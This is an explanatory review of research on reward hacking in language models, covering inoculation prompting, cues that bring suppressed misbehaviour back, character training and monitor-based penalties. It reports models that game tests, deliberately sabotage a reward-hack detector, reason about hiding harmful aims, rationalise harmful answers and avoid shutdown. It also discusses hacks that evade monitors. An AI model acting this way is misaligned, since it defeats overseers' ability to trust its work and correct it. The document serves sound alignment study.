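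In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Mia Taylor and colleagues wrote more than a thousand examples of harmless cheating on small tasks. In a typical example, a user requests a piece of writing and explains how it will be scored, and the answer exploits the scoring method instead of being well written. The researchers trained several finished models further on these examples, a process called fine-tuning. After this training, the models also hacked in new settings, for instance by choosing less knowledgeable graders. GPT-4.1 also misbehaved in ways unrelated to scoring. It wrote fantasies about ruling as a dictator, gave users dangerous advice and tried to avoid being shut down.

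*Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes a similar experiment with a larger dataset of 8,993 tasks, which vary in how much harm the hack would do. Models fine-tuned to hack when the harm was minor also hacked much more when it was serious. People who checked the scenarios found that 88 percent of those meant to allow hacking worked as intended, but only 64 percent of those meant to rule it out did, so the main findings are based on the scenarios that allow hacking.

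In both experiments the researchers supplied the cheating, and the models learned to imitate it. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, let a model at Anthropic discover for itself that hacking paid. They proceeded in three steps:

1. They took a model that had learned to predict text but had no training as an assistant, and gave it information about ways to hack programming tests. One trick is to end the program before any test can fail, so that the software reports a success.
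2. They trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. The tasks were real ones from Anthropic's own training that the researchers knew to be open to hacking.
3. They tested the model on other matters, such as its goals, its willingness to cooperate with criminals and its behaviour as a programming assistant.

The model learned to hack, as expected. At the same point in training, its scores got worse on every test of misbehaviour, although the training had not rewarded that misbehaviour. When the researchers asked the model about its goals, half of its answers included reasoning about how to hide harmful aims by appearing to behave well. When they asked it to help write a program for detecting reward hacking, it deliberately did the work badly in 12 percent of attempts.

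After ordinary safety training with chat-style questions, the model behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. The experiment shows that a model can develop this misbehaviour without anyone teaching it directly. It doesn't show how often this happens in normal training, because the researchers gave the model its knowledge of hacks and chose tasks that it could exploit.

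*Anthropic Deliberately Trained an Extremely Misaligned, Reward-Seeking AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the company has since deliberately trained a model to seek reward, to find out how badly it would behave. According to InternetUA's summary of Anthropic's August 2026 research, models that learned to cheat in training moved on to more serious misbehaviour.

### Permission to hack

Anthropic's researchers could prevent the spread by stopping the model from hacking at all, but that requires catching every hack. They found that they could also prevent it by letting the hacking continue and changing only how the hacking was described in the prompt. This method is called inoculation prompting, and two other teams developed it in 2025 for fine-tuning.

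Suppose a developer has a set of programming answers that teach useful skills, but many of them are cheats that work only on the examples in the test. The developer adds an instruction to each training prompt asking for code that works only on those examples, then trains the model on the unchanged answers. After training, the developer removes the instruction and tests the model on ordinary requests.

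Wichers and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a model with prompts that requested code that passes the given tests and fails on everything else. When the request was later removed, the model hacked less than one trained on the same answers with ordinary prompts, and it had still learned most of the useful skills. Tan and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, give a simpler example. If every training answer is in Spanish and in capital letters, and the training prompt includes "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answers English questions in English, but still in capitals.

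MacDiarmid and colleagues applied the idea to reinforcement learning. One of their prompts asked the model to hack whenever it could, because this would help the researchers understand their test environments. The model hacked in more than 99 percent of cases, but it misbehaved in other ways 75 to 90 percent less than a model trained the same way without that prompt.

Inoculation prompting can reduce reward hacking itself or the other misbehaviour that usually comes with it. Wichers and colleagues used it to reduce hacking on ordinary prompts after training. MacDiarmid and colleagues used it to reduce the other misbehaviour, while hacking remained almost universal in training. A developer who achieves only the second result still has a model that is very good at hacking.

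### What the permitted hack implies

MacDiarmid and colleagues think permission works because hacking normally implies dishonesty. In the text that models learn from, people who rig tests tend to be dishonest in other ways, so training that rewards a forbidden hack strengthens a dishonest character in general. A requested hack is compatible with a helpful character.

The argument has the same form as self-signalling. Suppose, using invented numbers, that before training a model's behaviour fits an honest character with 99 percent probability and a dishonest one with 1 percent. An honest character hacks without permission 2 percent of the time and a dishonest one 50 percent. One hack without permission lowers the probability of the honest character to 80 percent, and a second lowers it to 14 percent. If both characters would hack 90 percent of the time when asked to, any number of requested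 hacks leaves the probability at 99 percent.

Tan and colleagues suggest that training changes a model most when the target answer is one the model was unlikely to give, an explanation that doesn't involve character. If the prompt already makes a Spanish answer likely, training puts little pressure on the model to speak Spanish everywhere.

If so, a prompt that brings out the unwanted behaviour more strongly before training should inoculate better. Wichers and colleagues found that it usually does. For reward hacking in one model, the correlation was 0.57, so how strongly a prompt brought out hacking accounted for about a third of the variation in how well it inoculated. In their other three settings, the correlation ranged from 0.57 to 0.90. But one prompt that contained an example of hacking brought out no hacking before training and still inoculated well, and three prompts that brought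 out a lot of flattery hardly inoculated against it.

The model may instead learn the misbehaviour as thoroughly as before, but only for situations that resemble the training prompt. A test without the prompt would then give good results because it leaves out the situations in which the model misbehaves.

Innocence doesn't easily explain why some prompts work. Tan and colleagues trained a model on insecure code, which normally makes a model misbehave more widely. Prompts that mentioned "malice" prevented almost all of the wider misbehaviour, and prompts that only mentioned being "evil" were somewhat less effective. These prompts describe the code's author as malicious rather than excusing the code, which should make the character problem worse. A defender of the character explanation could reply that the malice belongs to a role the model is playing, but saying that the model behaves badly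 only in that role is close to the context explanation.

### When the behaviour comes back

The clearest way to tell the two explanations apart is to put the training prompt back and ask the model about something unrelated. The model should still behave well if permission kept it from developing a bad character, but the bad behaviour should return if the prompt only tied it to a context.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained models on answers that fitted Adolf Hitler, which can lead a model to say that it is Hitler. When training included one inoculation prompt, which asked for the kind of answer "a well-known 20th-century person might have given", no model claimed to be Hitler in ordinary use. When the researchers used the prompt again after training, the models identified as Hitler 90 percent of the time. Paraphrases of the prompt had a similar effect.

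A different prompt, "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", reduced misaligned answers to unrelated questions from 11 to 6 percent. But the rate rose significantly when the researchers told the model to "Adopt a HHH LLM character", where HHH stands for helpful, honest and harmless. This is probably because the instruction resembles the training prompt, which also asks the model to adopt a character.

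Tan and colleagues had seen something similar about six months earlier. They inoculated models while training them on insecure code, but the prompt "You write secure code" could still bring out wider misbehaviour. The prompt's meaning doesn't seem to determine the effect in either case, because a prompt can ask for the opposite of the bad behaviour and still trigger it.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports the same weakness in a related method, which first teaches the model an invented word for a kind of quarantine and then uses that word in the training prompts. The researchers measured misalignment on questions like those in training and on less familiar ones:

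| Cue in the prompt | Familiar questions | Less familiar questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Sandbox | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Simulation | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Quarantine | 0.51 | 0.37 |

The cues had this effect only after the fine-tuning. Negating the training prompt often still brought out misbehaviour, though the effect varied widely in strength between training runs. Programmers also use the words "sandbox" and "simulation" every day, so an ordinary prompt could accidentally trigger misbehaviour in a model with this weakness.

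*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared a model's internal activity under various prompts with its activity under the original training prompt. Prompts that produced more similar activity brought back more of the suppressed behaviour, and this similarity predicted the return better than similarity in wording or meaning did. The study covered two behaviours in one family of models, and it didn't change the internal activity directly, so it can't show that the similarity causes the return.

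Together these results favour the context explanation, at least for fine-tuning, but they don't rule out that permission also prevents some of the damage. Researchers could test this by restoring an inoculated model's training prompt and comparing its behaviour with that of a model trained the same way without inoculation. If both misbehave equally, inoculation has only made the misbehaviour depend on the prompt, but if the inoculated model still behaves better, it has learned less of the misbehaviour. Reinforcement learning needs its own version of this test, because there the model produces its own hacks and permission may change which ones it tries.

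### Prompts that fail, and a possible repair

Some inoculation prompts fail to bring out the behaviour they ask for. Wichers and colleagues found that none of their prompts made Qwen 2 hack before training, presumably because the model, which hadn't been taught to follow instructions, ignored them. In *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), prompts often failed to bring out bad medical advice or wider misbehaviour, perhaps because the models refused harmful requests. The best of ten rewordings of one prompt told the model to play "a villainous and wicked advisor". If refusals are the cause, models with better safety training will be harder to inoculate.

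*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tries to make the cue narrower by adding the inoculation prompt only to training examples that contain the unwanted behaviour. Clean examples get neutral or unrelated sentences, or a negated version of the inoculation prompt, so that the model also sees good behaviour under wording close to the cue. For example, a model might see "You write every response in ALL CAPS" before answers in capitals, and a negated version of that sentence before normal answers. The paper reports that this narrows the range of prompts that bring the behaviour back. However, the method requires sorting the examples first, which is much harder for a hack that nobody has noticed than for a behaviour the researchers planted themselves.

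## Which human mechanisms have a counterpart in language models

Inoculation prompting changes what a hack implies about a model, but the model often keeps hacking throughout training. Developers would prefer a model that refuses to hack because it is honest, and they try to produce one through character training. They usually write a description of the model's values, often called a constitution, and train the model on documents about the constitution and on answers that follow it. Lambert, who teaches a course on these methods, calls character training largely unexplored in public research as of mid-2026.

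Whether the human experiments tell us anything about such a model depends on which of the mechanisms behind human restraint it shares.

### Resisting a change to the self

According to the theory of self-concept maintenance, people limit how much they cheat because cheating more would force them to think worse of themselves. The closest counterpart in a language model is a tendency to resist changes to whatever it treats as itself. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five models on different definitions of "I", such as the file of trained parameters, the running process or the model's preferences. They taught each definition through 1,200 short exchanges that contained no goals or value judgements. Models that had learned "you are your preferences" rejected a plan to replace those preferences 24 percentage points more often than the original models.

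So training can give a model something to protect. If the parallel with people held, a model that identified with its honest preferences would also avoid hacks that might alter them. Hao and Ho didn't test that. Their models faced a proposal from someone else, whereas a student who inflates her score has to worry about what her own act reveals about her. It is also unclear what a model would regard as itself, since the researchers could train in any of five answers. A model that identifies only with its current conversation loses nothing if training changes later versions. A dishonest model with the same aversion to having its preferences changed would also resist correction.

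### Small hacks don't come free

A person can claim two extra grids without seeing herself differently, because that much cheating falls below Mazar and colleagues' threshold. A model with such a threshold would take minor shortcuts, refuse major ones and stay at that level. Reinforcement learning has no such threshold, because it strengthens any rewarded shortcut, however small. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes models that found some exploits by chance, were rewarded for them and then used them more.

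Betley (2026), in *RL creates split personas*, suggests that small offences can lead to large ones. Training can't reward a blatant hack that the model never tries, but rewarding slightly bad behaviour may lead the model to try worse behaviour, which training can then reward. This is a conjecture, although Anthropic investigated a similar progression in a controlled setting in 2024.

One result looks more like the human pattern. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson, Ivanov and Greenblatt (2026) trained two models on programming tasks that they could hack. Both learned to hack, and did so even in unfamiliar environments, but showed essentially no undesired behaviour on tests of character. A person who cheats without thinking worse of herself might look much the same. But she is thought to manage this by not seeing the act as cheating, whereas one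 of these models often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports serious misbehaviour after similar training, but not consistently across training runs.

Researchers who wanted a model to show a threshold have had to write it into the model's instructions. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) describes simulated people whose attitudes change only when their behaviour contradicts their view of themselves as moral or competent. This shows that a model can act out the rule when instructed, but it doesn't show that the model has a threshold of its own.

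### Another name for the hack

Suppose a programming model can't repair a function, so it writes code that recognises the test's input and returns the expected answer. It can truthfully describe this as "making the suite pass". If excuses matter for models as they seem to for people, we would expect a model with an honest character to hack mainly when such a description is available, and its reasoning to contain more excuses when training has instilled that character more firmly.

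The second prediction has some support. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, gave a small model, gpt-oss-20b, a constitution that told it to avoid harm and never to game an evaluation. They then rewarded it for breaking those rules, in one experiment by answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. The character-trained models gave 92 percent of their harmful answers after reasoning that the rules didn't apply, for example because a shiv was "just a small weapon". The figure for the original model, after the same rewards, was 34 percent. Khursheed and colleagues also cite Colognese and Ward, who found more of this reasoning in hacking models that had earlier been trained to have an anti-cheating character.

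Betley offers an explanation that doesn't involve a self-image. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen reasoning that a model sometimes produces. An honest character rarely writes that it is about to cheat, but it may write that the user wants the shortcut, or that the environment is a simulation. If the model then hacks and is rewarded, training strengthens the excuse along with the hack. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing a software package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation.

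A person's excuse for cheating protects her opinion of herself, but a model may produce an excuse only because that wording most easily leads to a reward. Researchers could test whether a model's hacking depends on its excuse by adding a rule that invalidates it. For example, if the model's excuse is that it is in a simulation, the rule could forbid the hack in simulations too. The model should then hack less if its hacking depends on the excuse. Otherwise, it should keep hacking, with a different excuse or none.

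### Reminders and labels

A line in a prompt has an advantage over a moral reminder for people because the model computes every word of its answer from text that includes the line. A student who recalls the Ten Commandments can stop thinking about them a minute later. Consistent with this difference, instructions have reduced reward hacking by more than reminders have reduced cheating in large human studies.

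Training can weaken them, though. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to accept harmful requests. An instruction to refuse them cut its acceptance rate from 100 to 26 percent, whereas the untrained model accepted none. Khursheed and colleagues put the constitution back into the prompt after rewarding harmful answers, but the rate of such answers stayed well above its original level. The human theory assumes that the standard is intact and people only need to pay attention to it, but training had reduced the standard's influence on these models' behaviour.

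Labels such as "cheater" differ more between people and models. If "Don't be a cheater" restrains a person, it does so because she foresees what cheating would imply about her. In training, what cheating implies about a model affects it only after it has cheated. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) expect any training example to make a model more like the sort of character who would give that answer to that prompt. MacDiarmid and colleagues explain inoculation prompting in the same way.

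On this account, noun wording such as "cheater" could backfire during training. If the prompt says that only a cheater would edit the tests, and training then rewards the edit, the edit is stronger evidence of a dishonest character than it would be without the label. After training, the same label could still work as an ordinary instruction not to edit the tests. To test this, researchers would have to compare noun and verb wording both during and after training.

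Labels can also reach a model through its training data. In 2025 Anthropic trained models on documents that only discussed whether Claude tends to reward hack, and this affected how much the models hacked.

After training, a model can also shift its stated opinions to match what it has just done in a conversation. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, an older model, write essays for or against Vladimir Putin. It then rated him in line with its essay, even though the prompt told it to ignore the essay. The difference in ratings between the two kinds of essay was larger when the prompt had offered a choice of which to write (*d* = 4.2) than when it had not (*d* = 3.2). People also change their attitudes more after acts they chose freely, and Lehr and colleagues take this effect of choice in GPT-4o as a sign of something like a self. But a model might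 produce the same pattern if it has learned from human writing that people who choose a position usually believe it. In either case, the opinion followed the act, so a model that has just hacked might describe hacking more favourably afterwards.

### Rewards that change the cheater

The biggest difference between people and models is what a reward does. A student who earns $5 for grids she didn't solve has the money, but the payment doesn't directly change her view of herself as honest. In reinforcement learning, the reward is a number that the training program uses to alter the model, not something the model keeps. If honesty lowers the score, training makes the model less honest. The contrast isn't absolute, because people also form habits from what gets rewarded.

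A simplified example shows how much an honest identity might help. Suppose identity training cuts a model's initial hacking rate from 5 to 3 percent, and each later update raises the log-odds of hacking, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) for a hacking rate *p*, by 0.1. The log-odds are −2.94 at 5 percent, −3.48 at 3 percent and zero at 50 percent. Hacking would therefore reach 50 percent after about 35 updates with identity training, compared with about 29 without it.

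| Updates | Hacking rate without identity training | Hacking rate with identity training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 3% |
| 10 | 13% | 8% |
| 20 | 28% | 19% |
| 30 | 51% | 38% |
| 40 | 74% | 63% |
| 60 | 96% | 93% |

Here identity training only delays hacking by five or six updates. In real training, the updates should be weaker while hacking is rare, because a model has to try a hack before training can reward it. If the size of the updates were proportional to the hacking rate, the model with identity training would take about two-thirds longer to reach 50 percent, instead of about a fifth longer. If identity training stopped the model from ever trying a hack, training would have no hacks to reward. Small reductions from an already low rate may therefore matter more than they do in the table.

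The results of Khursheed and colleagues' experiment with harmful requests closely resemble those in the table. After 60 steps of training, the original model gave harmful answers to 82 percent of the rewritten requests and the character-trained models to 60 percent. After 120 steps, the rates were about the same. Leaving the rule against harm out of the constitution made little difference to the delay, so the rule itself didn't cause it.

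On a set of realistic programming tasks, the character-trained models hacked about as often as the original model before anyone rewarded hacking, and they learned to hack once the rewards began. But after the same training, they hacked about half as often as the original model on short writing tasks unlike those in training.

### Penalising the hack or rewarding the identity

A detector that catches some hacks can slow the growth of hacking or reverse it. Suppose a caught hack lowers the log-odds of hacking by 0.1, as much as a missed one raises them. If the detector catches a quarter of hacks, the average update raises the log-odds by only 0.05, and the hacking rate takes about 70 updates to climb from 3 to 50 percent. If it catches more than half, the rate falls.

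This assumes that every hack is equally easy to catch. Suppose instead that hacks start out evenly split between two kinds, and that the detector always catches the first kind and never catches the second. The second kind starts at 1.5 percent and grows as if there were no detector, reaching 50 percent after about 42 updates. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* warns that training against a monitor could lead to this sort of evasive behaviour.

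Developers can also reward the identity itself, but where they do so matters. Khursheed and colleagues devoted about a quarter of each training step to questions about the constitution, including some about not gaming a metric, and rewarded answers that followed the constitution. The models hacked no less in their programming tasks, so good answers in conversation didn't carry over to the code.

Zhao and colleagues had much more success with a penalty on drifting away from a reference persona. It cut hacking from between 42 and 55 percent to at most 0.2 percent, and the model still became more accurate. In the simplified example, suppose each update adds 0.1 to the log-odds of hacking, but the penalty pulls them back by a tenth of the distance they have moved from their starting value. Hacking then levels off at 8 percent for the model that started at 3 percent and at 13 percent for the one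 that started at 5, so the advantage from identity training lasts. But the penalty limits how far the model's outputs can move from a reference, which would hold back a new habit of hacking whether or not the model had anything like a self-image.

### Is a model's character a real cause?

Some developers treat a model's character as a cause of its behaviour. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) uses human concepts by default because Claude's training relies so heavily on human text. Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, argue that models use the same internal patterns to represent their assistant character as to represent people in stories. They cite an experiment on one such pattern, which also responds to quotes from morally dubious characters. Strengthening the pattern increased a model's misbehaviour, and suppressing it reduced the misbehaviour. OpenAI has reported misaligned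 models that sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their reasoning.

The effects of character training can also last. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained a model on documents about its constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs. This reduced its blackmail rate in a test from 65 to 19 percent. In a related experiment, the gains from such documents survived later reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to hack in environments that encourage it.

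Some researchers doubt that a single character governs everything a model does. Betley argues that reinforcement learning puts no pressure on a model to be consistent, so it can learn to be honest in conversation and ruthless in difficult programming tasks. Marks and colleagues take seriously the similar possibility that a simple mechanism picks whichever character scores best. According to Qureshi's summary of an interview with Owain Evans, the researcher thinks that most sophisticated behaviour works through personas but that reward hacking may be partly an exception.

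Another rival explanation is that models learn to do what graders reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to measure this tendency, and Betley reports that it grew during training. This explanation would account for hacking without reference to honesty, although Betley thinks both explanations may be right, each for different kinds of misbehaviour.

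The word "self-image" also suggests more than the experiments have measured. *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026), which collected models' preferences among descriptions of themselves, warns against treating these rankings as evidence of morally relevant desires. Even models' descriptions of themselves are unstable, as Kutasov and colleagues found when models gave different answers about what Claude thinks than about what "you" think.

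Self-image restrains a person only if she cares what kind of person she is and foresees how cheating would change her view of herself. The evidence from models shows only that descriptions of a character can change behaviour. This can explain inoculation prompting, but it gives no reason to expect a model to give up reward to keep a good opinion of itself. A more direct test would be to strengthen and weaken a model's internal pattern for honesty while it works on tasks it could hack, and measure whether the hacking rate changes.
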